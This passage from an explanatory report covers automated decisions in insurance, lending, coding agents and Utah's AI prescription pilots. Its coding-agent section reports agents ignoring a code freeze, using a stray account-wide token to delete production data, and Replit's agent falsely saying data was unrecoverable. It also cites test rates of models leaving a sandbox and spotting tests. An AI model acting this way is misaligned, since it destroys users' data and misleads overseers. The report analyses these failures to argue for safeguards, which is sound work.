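| Policies for reviewing skilled nursing stays, back to January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it doesn't use the tool |
| Savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
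| Records of government investigations into its use of AI on post-acute claims | Internal investigations into its other AI tools |
| Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of post-acute coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |

Elkins also ordered the company to turn over its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and to identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

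The coordinators' records may be the most useful. UnitedHealth had argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care, but Elkins found documents about the targets "directly relevant". If the 1% target existed and affected whom coordinators referred, those records should show it.

Without the data and source code, the plaintiffs can't rerun the model on Lokken's case or test its accuracy. That limit suits a contract claim about who made the decisions, but the lawsuit may end without anyone outside the company learning how accurate the estimates are. The documents won't be public, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

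Elkins cited the Senate investigation as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The overall rate did more than double, but it includes the facilities where, as she accepted elsewhere in the same order, the company doesn't use the tool. The figure is good enough for deciding whether documents were relevant, which was all she was doing, but it would be much weaker as proof at trial.

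UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents. It later asked to add a new defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for amendments had passed over a year earlier. They seek damages on the theory that members overpaid for their insurance. Under that theory, a member might be owed money even if the denial was medically correct, because she had paid for a doctor's decision and not received one.

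Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later. The case was then still a proposed class action, and the court had not ruled on whether the company broke its promise.

### Bulk denials without a learned model

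Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure code on a claim with the diagnosis code. For example, the insurer's list might accept a certain scan for patients with kidney stones but not for patients with back pain. A claim for the scan with a back-pain code would fail the match, and the software would put it in a batch for a doctor to refuse. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors signed about one such denial a second. Cigna is contesting the case.

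At that speed a doctor can't even open a patient's file. This is nominal review, in which a person formally makes a decision but in practice confirms what software has already determined. The problem alleged at Cigna can arise without a learned model, from any software that produces refusals faster than people can consider them, provided that few patients appeal.

The rule-based system is easier to correct, though. A kidney specialist could read the list, notice a missing diagnosis and have it added, which would fix every later claim of that kind. The estimate of Walter's stay has no equivalent line to correct. Treating an average as a limit is also a mistake specific to predictions, since a list of codes doesn't estimate how long he will take to walk again.

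Time per case is the easiest measure of review in name only, but it detects only extreme examples. A doctor could spend ten minutes on Walter's file and still give the estimate too much weight. The rate at which doctors agree with the software is harder to interpret, because 98% agreement could mean that the software is very good or that nobody is checking it.

An insurer could test whether the estimate affects doctors' decisions by giving the same 200 old files to two groups of doctors, with an estimate of 17 days attached for one group and 27 days for the other. If the first group ended coverage by day 17 in 60% of cases and the second in 35%, the estimate would be changing the decision for a quarter of the patients. If both groups ended coverage by day 17 in the same share of cases, the result would support UnitedHealth's claim that its doctors don't rely on the number. The experiment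 would miss any influence the estimate has through review dates and referrals, before a doctor sees the file.

The Senate subcommittee's staff recommended that insurers be required to disclose how they use predictive technology, and that their internal committees write rules to stop the technology from influencing reviewers. Medicare already allows software to help predict a length of stay, as long as the coverage decision is based on the individual patient's circumstances. The staff complained that Medicare had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction separate from the coverage decision.

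Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but in January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Private companies use AI and other software to screen requests for selected treatments, though only a clinician can refuse one. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse. Medicare could have independent clinicians check a random sample of refusals, as the Inspector General did with the private insurers, to find out whether this incentive is distorting decisions, since that can't be determined from the number of refusals or successful appeals.

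## Earnest Operations: automatic refusals around a learned lending model

Earnest Operations is a US company that makes and refinances private student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it chose borrowers and priced their loans. Earnest used fixed rules to refuse some applicants outright and models to score the rest, and for several years its employees could override the scores. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged that the rules, the models and the overrides all caused harm.

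The fullest account is the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. No court has tested the allegations. Earnest denies them and says it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

### From prescreen to override

Earnest's process generally had three stages, called prescreen decline, quick decline and risk score. The first two included knockout rules, which refuse anyone who fails a fixed condition. Earnest's models, which changed over the years, produced a score used to recommend whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate.

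Written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the recommendation. The attorney general alleged that, until 2018, underwriters (the employees who assess applications) could in practice override the recommendation on their own. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to weigh them and no set way to record an exception. For example, an underwriter could give a discount to an applicant who worked at a top law firm, even if the score indicated a higher rate.

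| Point in the process | Alleged problem | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout rule at prescreen | Refused non-citizens without a green card | 30 June 2023 |
| Refinancing model | Counted the default rate at the applicant's college | 13 September 2017 |
| Overrides | Gave some similar applicants different outcomes | 2018 |
| Refusal notices | Gave wrong or vague reasons | Not stated |

The settlement uses "Artificial Intelligence Model" for any algorithmic program that automates lending decisions, so the term doesn't always mean a learned model. Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, so it was closer to rule-based automation.

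Earnest began offering new student loans in 2019. The attorney general alleged that it designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model predicts what Earnest would have decided, which may differ from whether the applicant will repay. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar flaw, since it learned when clinicians would act. If an underwriter favoured a lawyer in 2016, a model could copy that decision years after Earnest had restricted overrides.

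### The green-card rule

A green card gives a non-citizen the right to live in the United States permanently. If a non-citizen had no green card, Earnest refused them before they had submitted a full application, so it never assessed whether they could repay.

A lender has some reason to consider immigration status, because a borrower on a temporary visa may leave the country and debts are harder to collect abroad. Federal rules let lenders consider it for that reason. But a knockout rule makes that one fact decisive, so a surgeon on a work visa who earns $200,000 gets the same refusal as a visa holder with no income.

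The attorney general alleged that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. This is weaker than saying she had measured one, and the settlement doesn't give the number of people the rule turned away.

### The college default rate

The US Department of Education calculates a cohort default rate for each college, which measures how often its former students default on their loans. Earnest's refinancing model turned this rate into points in the applicant's score.

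Suppose Alicia and Tom each earn $65,000, owe $30,000 and have never missed a payment. (The people and their points are invented.) The default rate is 12% at Alicia's college and 3% at Tom's. If the scorecard gives 10 points for her college and 40 for his, she scores 30 points lower because other borrowers from her college defaulted more often, and she may pay more interest or get no loan.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants. A scorecard can have this effect without any information about race if Black and Hispanic applicants more often attended colleges with high default rates. The settlement doesn't give the size of the difference.

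The variable might still have helped to predict default, because a college's record could reflect the quality of its teaching or its graduates' job prospects. But people who refinance have usually left college already, and the lender can look at their salary and payment history. Earnest could have compared the model's accuracy with and without the variable, and dropped the variable if the difference was small. According to the attorney general, Earnest did not test how such inputs affected different groups.

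### Reasons from a drop-down menu

US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. Earnest's employees chose up to three from a drop-down menu, but versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. When the true reason was missing, employees picked another one.

Earnest later deployed a model to generate the reasons for refusing applications. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its result.

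The reasons on the menu therefore did not match what the scoring model had measured, and the mismatch raised no error because every entry on the menu was a valid reason. Alicia might read that her income was too low, spend a year getting a raise, and apply again, but still lose the same 30 points for her college.

### What refusals do to the evidence

A knockout rule also makes it harder to tell whether the lender's decisions are good, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is a general finding about lending, and the attorney general did not allege it against Earnest. The same information was missing in the Equifax case, but that error lasted about three weeks, whereas a lender with a knockout rule lacks it for as long as the rule is in use.

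Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The label is the outcome a model learns to predict, here repayment or default, and earlier decisions determine which cases have one.

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications. Its knockout rule refuses 200 people, and its model refuses another 200 and approves 600, of whom 30 default. A manager wants to know whether the rule is worth keeping. Here are two possibilities:

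| | The rule refuses good borrowers | The rule refuses bad borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults if the 200 had got loans | 8 (4%) | 60 (30%) |
| Defaults the lender sees | 30 of 600 | 30 of 600 |
| Default rate the lender sees | 5% | 5% |

The lender's records are identical in both cases. The manager might take the low default rate as proof that the rule works, but the rate would be 5% either way.

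The records can't settle how the model would do without the rule, either. Suppose it would approve 150 of the 200. The lender would then have 750 loans and somewhere between 30 and 180 defaults, a rate of 4% to 24%. In general, if a lender has *n* loans with *d* defaults and dropping the rule would add *m* loans, the new default rate lies in this range:

*d* / (*n* + *m*) ≤ new rate ≤ (*d* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

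The width of the range is *m* / (*n* + *m*), here 20 percentage points. More repayment records don't narrow the range if they all come from people who passed the rule.

D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check a model's decisions where it was stricter than the company's loan officers, because those applicants had received loans, but he had nothing to check them against where it was more lenient.

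Tests on approved borrowers also make a model look better than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that these borrowers are the ones a lender already expected to be least risky, so they don't represent everybody who applies. The bias is harder to correct if staff refuse people for reasons that aren't among the model's inputs. For example, a lender might turn down applicants with a court judgment against them despite their good scores. The approved applicants with good scores would then be safer than the refused ones, and the model couldn't tell them apart.

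Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. One method labels them with the predictions of a model trained on approved applicants, but this can spread that model's mistakes. Another gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones. That doesn't work well for a knockout rule, because nobody who fails the rule ever gets a loan. A two-year credit history may indicate a different risk for a 40-year-old engineer who arrived two years ago on a work visa than for a 20-year-old American, and the lender has no loans to engineers like her. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, also warn that standard corrections often fail even when no hidden factors influenced the decisions.

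The most direct solution is to lend to a random sample of the refused applicants. If the lender in the example approved 100 of the 200 and eight defaulted, it would estimate a default rate of 8%, give or take about five points. That would rule out the 30% in the table, but the lender would lose money on the eight bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues, who are among the few researchers to have had this kind of data, found that reject inference improved scoring only modestly. Correcting the way lenders evaluate their models was more promising. The results suggest that using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to approve could raise profit by about 8%.

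### Why a fair model is not enough

A lender doesn't need repayment records to find out whether it approves one group less often than another. It only needs to count decisions, but it has to count all of them. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, again with invented numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed the knockout rule | 980 | 700 |
| Approved by the model | 735 | 525 |
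| Approved after overrides | 775 | 535 |

The model approves 75% of the people it scores in each group, so a test of the model alone finds no difference. Yet 77.5% of group A end up with an approval and only 53.5% of group B. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of 0.69, which is the product of the ratios at each step:

0.714 (rule) × 1.000 (model) × 0.966 (overrides) ≈ 0.69

Most of the gap comes from the rule, and the overrides add a little. Steps can also offset each other, so a lender that found a gap in its model might make the overall result worse by fixing only that gap.

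To run such a test, a lender has to keep records on everyone who applies, including those it refuses automatically. The records need to show which rule caused each automatic refusal, what score the other applicants got, whether anyone changed the outcome, and what interest rate each borrower received. The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. US lenders generally can't ask about race outside mortgage lending, so analysts often estimate it from names and addresses.

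Earnest used a knockout rule to refuse people at prescreen, before they had supplied full information, so it may not have had enough data to work out what its model would have done with them.

Repayment records matter when the lender has to justify a gap it has found. It might defend its green-card rule by arguing that the people it refuses are bad risks, but the rule prevents it from collecting the evidence. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most technical methods for making models fair don't adjust for missing outcomes, so they often don't help here.

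### What Earnest agreed to do

The settlement treats models, knockout rules and human judgement separately. Earnest must test its models for unfair effects every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must test its knockout rules on the same schedule, put a named person in charge of that testing, and keep a list of each rule's features, thresholds and dates of use. It must also train its underwriters, control their overrides and keep a written record of every decision they make. Finally, Earnest must adopt a model risk management policy, as supervisory guidance has long encouraged banks to do.

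The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also barred Earnest from using the college default rate or the college's rank in any current or future model. Earnest must end the green-card rule if it is still in use and make sure that no model replicates it. A model trained on old decisions could otherwise learn to refuse the same people. Every refusal notice must give specific and accurate reasons, and Earnest must have methods to check them.

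The settlement doesn't explicitly require Earnest to test the final outcomes of the whole process, so Earnest could test each part and still miss how the parts combine. But Earnest must keep the inputs, prediction, decision, price and repayment history for each account, which would supply most of the data for such a test. Ending the green-card rule should also produce repayment records for applicants without green cards, if Earnest approves some of them.

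Massachusetts Attorney General Campbell said the settlement would "put lenders on notice" (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Her office had advised in April 2024 that existing state consumer protection and discrimination law applies to AI.

### The 2026 change in federal rules

The allegations about the college default rate and the green-card rule rely largely on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful discrimination because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. When Earnest settled, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included this theory under the name "effects test". A lender could defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no practice with less unequal effects could reasonably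 meet that need as well.

The CFPB has since removed the effects test. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion now breaks the federal rules only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. A lender would still be liable for scoring colleges in order to keep out Black applicants, but not for scoring them without considering the effect.

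The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court found in employment and housing laws. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race when they write their policies, or avoid useful innovations. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the consumer law group NCLC, replies that the Court has read "on the basis of" more broadly, and that Congress had the effects test in mind when it extended the Act in 1976. The CFPB accepts that congressional reports from the time support the test, but gives more weight to the text. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the test applies to credit.

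In its official commentary on the new rule, the CFPB says that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively", and that unequal treatment could arise where lenders combine them with individual discretion. This fits the concern about Earnest's overrides. But it doesn't address the college default rate, which could put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage even if the scorecard applied it identically to everyone.

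Massachusetts could probably still bring much of the same case. Campbell alleged that using the college default rate was unfair under state law and also breached the federal Act, and NCLC expects the CFPB's reading to have little influence on how state courts interpret state law. Federal law still requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal. Borrowers in states with weaker laws have less protection, because the federal housing law that still recognises disparate impact covers home loans but not ordinary student loans.

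The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two firms had sued in Washington in May to overturn it but did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

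## Coding agents that deleted production data

In the earlier cases, models returned a number or an estimate, and a rule or an employee acted on it. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, can return a command instead. In 2025 and 2026, several coding agents deleted data that businesses were using. In the two best-documented cases, the user had told the agent not to do such things, but the software that received the agent's commands did not enforce that instruction.

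### When a model's output is a command

Programmers usually keep a copy of the live production system, called staging or development, for trying out changes. Deleting a database in staging does little harm, but deleting one in production can stop a business.

The software that manages these systems often has both a dashboard, which is a website for people, and an API, which is for scripts. The dashboard may show a warning that the user must confirm before an action goes ahead. A script gets access to the API with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. APIs often don't give warnings, because scripts can't evaluate them.

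Deletion commands were fairly safe as long as somebody had thought about each one in advance. A person who deletes a database generally knows why, and a script takes the same steps each time, so its author can test it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that an agent picks its steps as it works, and its picture of the task may be wrong. He works for Railway, which hosts other companies' software, and was writing after an agent had used Railway's API to delete a customer's production data. The API couldn't detect that an agent was calling, because an agent's command with a valid token looks the same as one from a tested script.

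### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service for vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an agent in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, tried it in July 2025. After about nine days, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but some may not have been about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes him on the warnings in connection with a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. Lemkin tried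 to impose another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

The agent could reach live data because Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported. Lemkin hadn't realised this. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. It said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work for the database. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that rollbacks covered database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks. Like the agents that Kaynar and colleagues gave incomplete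 data, Replit's agent stated a wrong answer as fact. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it.

The agent's account of its own behaviour needs the same caution. It wrote that it had panicked and "destroyed months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been using Replit for less than two weeks, and heise online put his loss at about 100 hours. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a plausible explanation, which may not describe the actual cause.

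Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

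According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. A mistake by the agent can still reach live data when the user publishes a new version of the app, because Replit then applies changes in the development database's structure, such as a deleted column, to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection at that point depends on how carefully the user reads. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's data.

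### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a popular coding agent, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own soon afterwards. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

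The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it was account-scoped, the broadest kind Railway offers, so it gave access to everything in the account.

The agent sent Railway a single request. Without the technical wrapping, it contained this:

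```
token:    [Crane's token]
command:  volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The command specifies a volume but no environment. Cloudflare's faulty query similarly specified a table but no database. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the production volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation step. If someone had deleted it through Railway's dashboard, the company would have kept the data for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind.

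The deletion seems to have erased the volume's backups too. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

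The data still existed. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The API command had also deleted the entries for the backups, which made them look unavailable on the dashboard. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

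Lemkin and Crane both believed for a time that recoverable data was permanently lost. Replit's agent had misinformed Lemkin, and Railway's dashboard had misled Crane. Wrong information about recovery causes further harm because people start to rebuild by hand and might overwrite or abandon data they could have restored.

Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

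Railway could have closed this gap sooner. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two volumes attached to one database tried to remove one with the same API command and deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. If the off-site copies cover every customer, as Abdelwahab says, this customer's data may have been recoverable too.

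### Instructions in words and permissions in software

Suppose Maria's insurer doesn't want its agent to pay out more than $5,000 without asking. It could put that rule in the agent's instructions, which the model processes along with Maria's emails and the plumber's invoice. This makes a larger payment less likely. Or the insurer could give the agent a login for which the payment program rejects any sum above $5,000, regardless of what the model does.

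Lemkin and Crane relied on instructions to the model. Their agents' permissions were much broader:

| | What the user had told the agent | What the software let the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing without permission | Change the only database, which held live data |
| PocketOS | Run nothing destructive unless asked | Delete any volume in the Railway account |

None of the instructions reached the software that carried out the commands. Railway's API received a token, a command and the name of a volume, which did not indicate that Crane's agent was supposed to be working in staging. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

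Written instructions also have gaps. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, though a sensible reader would see that whoever wrote the rule wouldn't want that either. The model had to extend the rule to cover this case, and it failed to.

Crane thought the token was for managing domains, but Railway's software accepted it for the whole account. The earlier example of the insurer's payment program involved a similar mismatch over authority.

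Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had a token with narrower access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that its website didn't make the choice obvious.

A token limited to one environment might not have helped, though. Crane wanted to manage domains, which are mostly for live services, so he would probably have needed a production token, which could presumably still have deleted the production volume. He needed a token that could change domains but not delete storage. Abdelwahab mentions permissions this specific only for outside apps that log in through Railway on a user's behalf. Crane's complaint seems justified on this point, even if he was wrong that Railway offered no narrower tokens.

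### Amazon's Kiro and the dispute over cause

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage after an engineer used Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon employees, who were among the report's sources, said engineers had let the tools act without oversight, with the same permissions as a human operator and no mandatory review by a colleague, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

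Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the outage was limited to one region and to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, and that it didn't affect any storage or database service. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's public statement doesn't say whether the engineer saw such a request and approved it.

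Employees also linked a second outage to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service, which suggests that something smaller did happen.

Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the mistake, but an agent did. Madden (2026) supports Amazon's view in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, arguing that deletions like these are failures of tools, not agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database software and was promoting a version designed to prevent such deletions.

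Amazon is right that people can make the same mistakes. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April apparently did so without an agent. But "coincidence" is too strong a word for the agents' role. Crane's token did no known harm until an agent went looking for it, and a person with a routine staging task would probably not have searched unrelated files for a credential.

Agents also run more commands than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers and agents both destroy something important once in every 100,000 commands. An engineer who runs 50 commands a day would make such a mistake about once in eight working years, while a set of agents that runs 2,000 a day would make one about every ten weeks. A company that could tolerate loose permissions when only engineers used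 them may not be able to once agents use them too.

### Which single change would have been enough?

One way to test the competing explanations is to change one thing at a time and ask whether the loss would still have happened.

| Single change | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys its instructions or asks first | No loss | No loss | No outage, if the engineer says no |
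| The agent's permissions exclude the deletion | No loss | No loss | No outage |
| A second person must approve the deletion | No loss, if that person pays attention | No loss, if that person pays attention | No outage, if that person pays attention |
| The deletion is easy to undo | Already true, but the agent denied it | Short outage | Perhaps a shorter outage |

Each loss required both an agent that took a destructive step and software that allowed it, so removing either would have prevented the loss. Amazon can truthfully say that correct access settings would have prevented its outage, and its critics can also be right that a more careful agent would have prevented it.

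An engineer can test a permission by trying the forbidden command and checking that the software refuses it. A better model or a clearer instruction makes the command less likely, but nobody can be sure that the agent will never issue it. This seems to be the best argument for fixing permissions first, and it holds even if the agent deserves most of the blame.

Limiting permissions can't prevent every mistaken deletion, because an agent needs some permissions to do its job. An agent that removes old production volumes must have permission to delete production volumes, and the same permission lets it delete the wrong one. Some developers therefore add software that checks each tool call before it runs. Others require confirmation or make deletions reversible.

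A confirmation step works only if the agent can't complete it, and an agent can type "DELETE" into a prompt. Crane wants approval to go through a separate channel, such as a text message to a person. Older versions of Prisma's software offered to reset a database that no longer matched its expected structure, and typing "y" would erase all the data. Prisma first removed that offer, and later versions block the most destructive commands from an agent until a human consents. This safeguard depends on the software detecting that an agent is calling it.

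People also stop reading confirmations if they see too many. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests may have been fine, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the loss of attention resembles the alert fatigue that sepsis warnings can cause. A user who has approved 40 harmless commands in a morning may approve the deletion of a database without reading the request.

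It therefore makes sense to save confirmations for irreversible actions, and to make as many actions reversible as possible. Railway does this for volumes, which can be restored within 48 hours of deletion. The window doesn't cover data deleted inside a volume that still exists. Another Railway customer lost tables to a command run inside a production database, while the volume itself survived (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

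A separate backup covers both cases. If PocketOS had stored a nightly copy with another company, it would have been missing at most a day of bookings, instead of three months, while Railway looked for the rest. The copy also has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that finds one token in a stray file may find the backup's token in another.

### Later incidents and current rates

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that another agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit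 weeks before release* describes a case outside programming, in which the agent had access to a studio's production server. These reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody publishes the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Developers' own tests give actual rates, though for a somewhat different behaviour. Anthropic measured how often its models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox, the closed-off area in which they were supposed to work. It had weakened the sandbox on purpose. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the rates in November 2026 were:

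| Model | Share of scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, which suggests that these failures depend on the model's behaviour as well as its tools.

Still, 3.1% is about one scenario in 32. If an agent did 100 independent tasks that each offered a similar opportunity, it would have about a 96% chance of going out of bounds at least once. Most everyday tasks probably offer no such opportunity, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Most incidents would also do less damage than the one at PocketOS, where the token happened to give access to the whole account.

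A model might respect the limits of a sandbox partly because it has recognised the test, which is another reason the test results may not carry over to real work. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Permissions don't have this weakness, because an API that blocks the deletion of a volume without the right token does so both in tests and in production.

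## Utah's prescription pilots: a learned model confined by fixed rules

Utah is running trials in which AI systems prescribe medicines. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. Nolla Health's AI has issued new prescriptions for acne since October 2026. A third company, Legion Health, has a separate agreement under which its AI renews certain psychiatric medicines. Doctronic's and Nolla's systems may each prescribe only a limited range of state-approved drugs. The state agreed on these limits with the two companies before any patient used the systems, whereas Replit and Railway tightened their limits after agents deleted customers' data.

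Normally only licensed people may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a year for a company that follows an agreed safety plan. The state calls this regulatory mitigation and says it isn't an endorsement of the product.

### How the AI renews a prescription

Suppose a patient named Carl has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for six years, and his prescription has run out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out what happens next.

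Carl opens a free account, and an outside company verifies his identity. He uploads a photo of his pill bottle, and image-recognition software reads the name, drug and dose. The system then checks Surescripts, a service that supplies records of filled prescriptions. Next, Carl answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the AI approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to his pharmacy. Carl pays $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

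Fixed rules answer some of the questions along the way, and the AI answers others:

| Question | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Is this Carl? | Outside identity check |
| What drug and dose does he take? | AI reads the photo, and a rule compares it with Surescripts |
| May the system renew this drug? | Fixed list of 192 drugs |
| May it start a new drug or change a dose? | Fixed rule: never |
| How long may the renewal last? | Fixed rule: 30, 60 or 90 days |
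| Is the drug still right for him? | AI |
| Does a physician need to see the case? | Fixed triggers and the AI's judgement |

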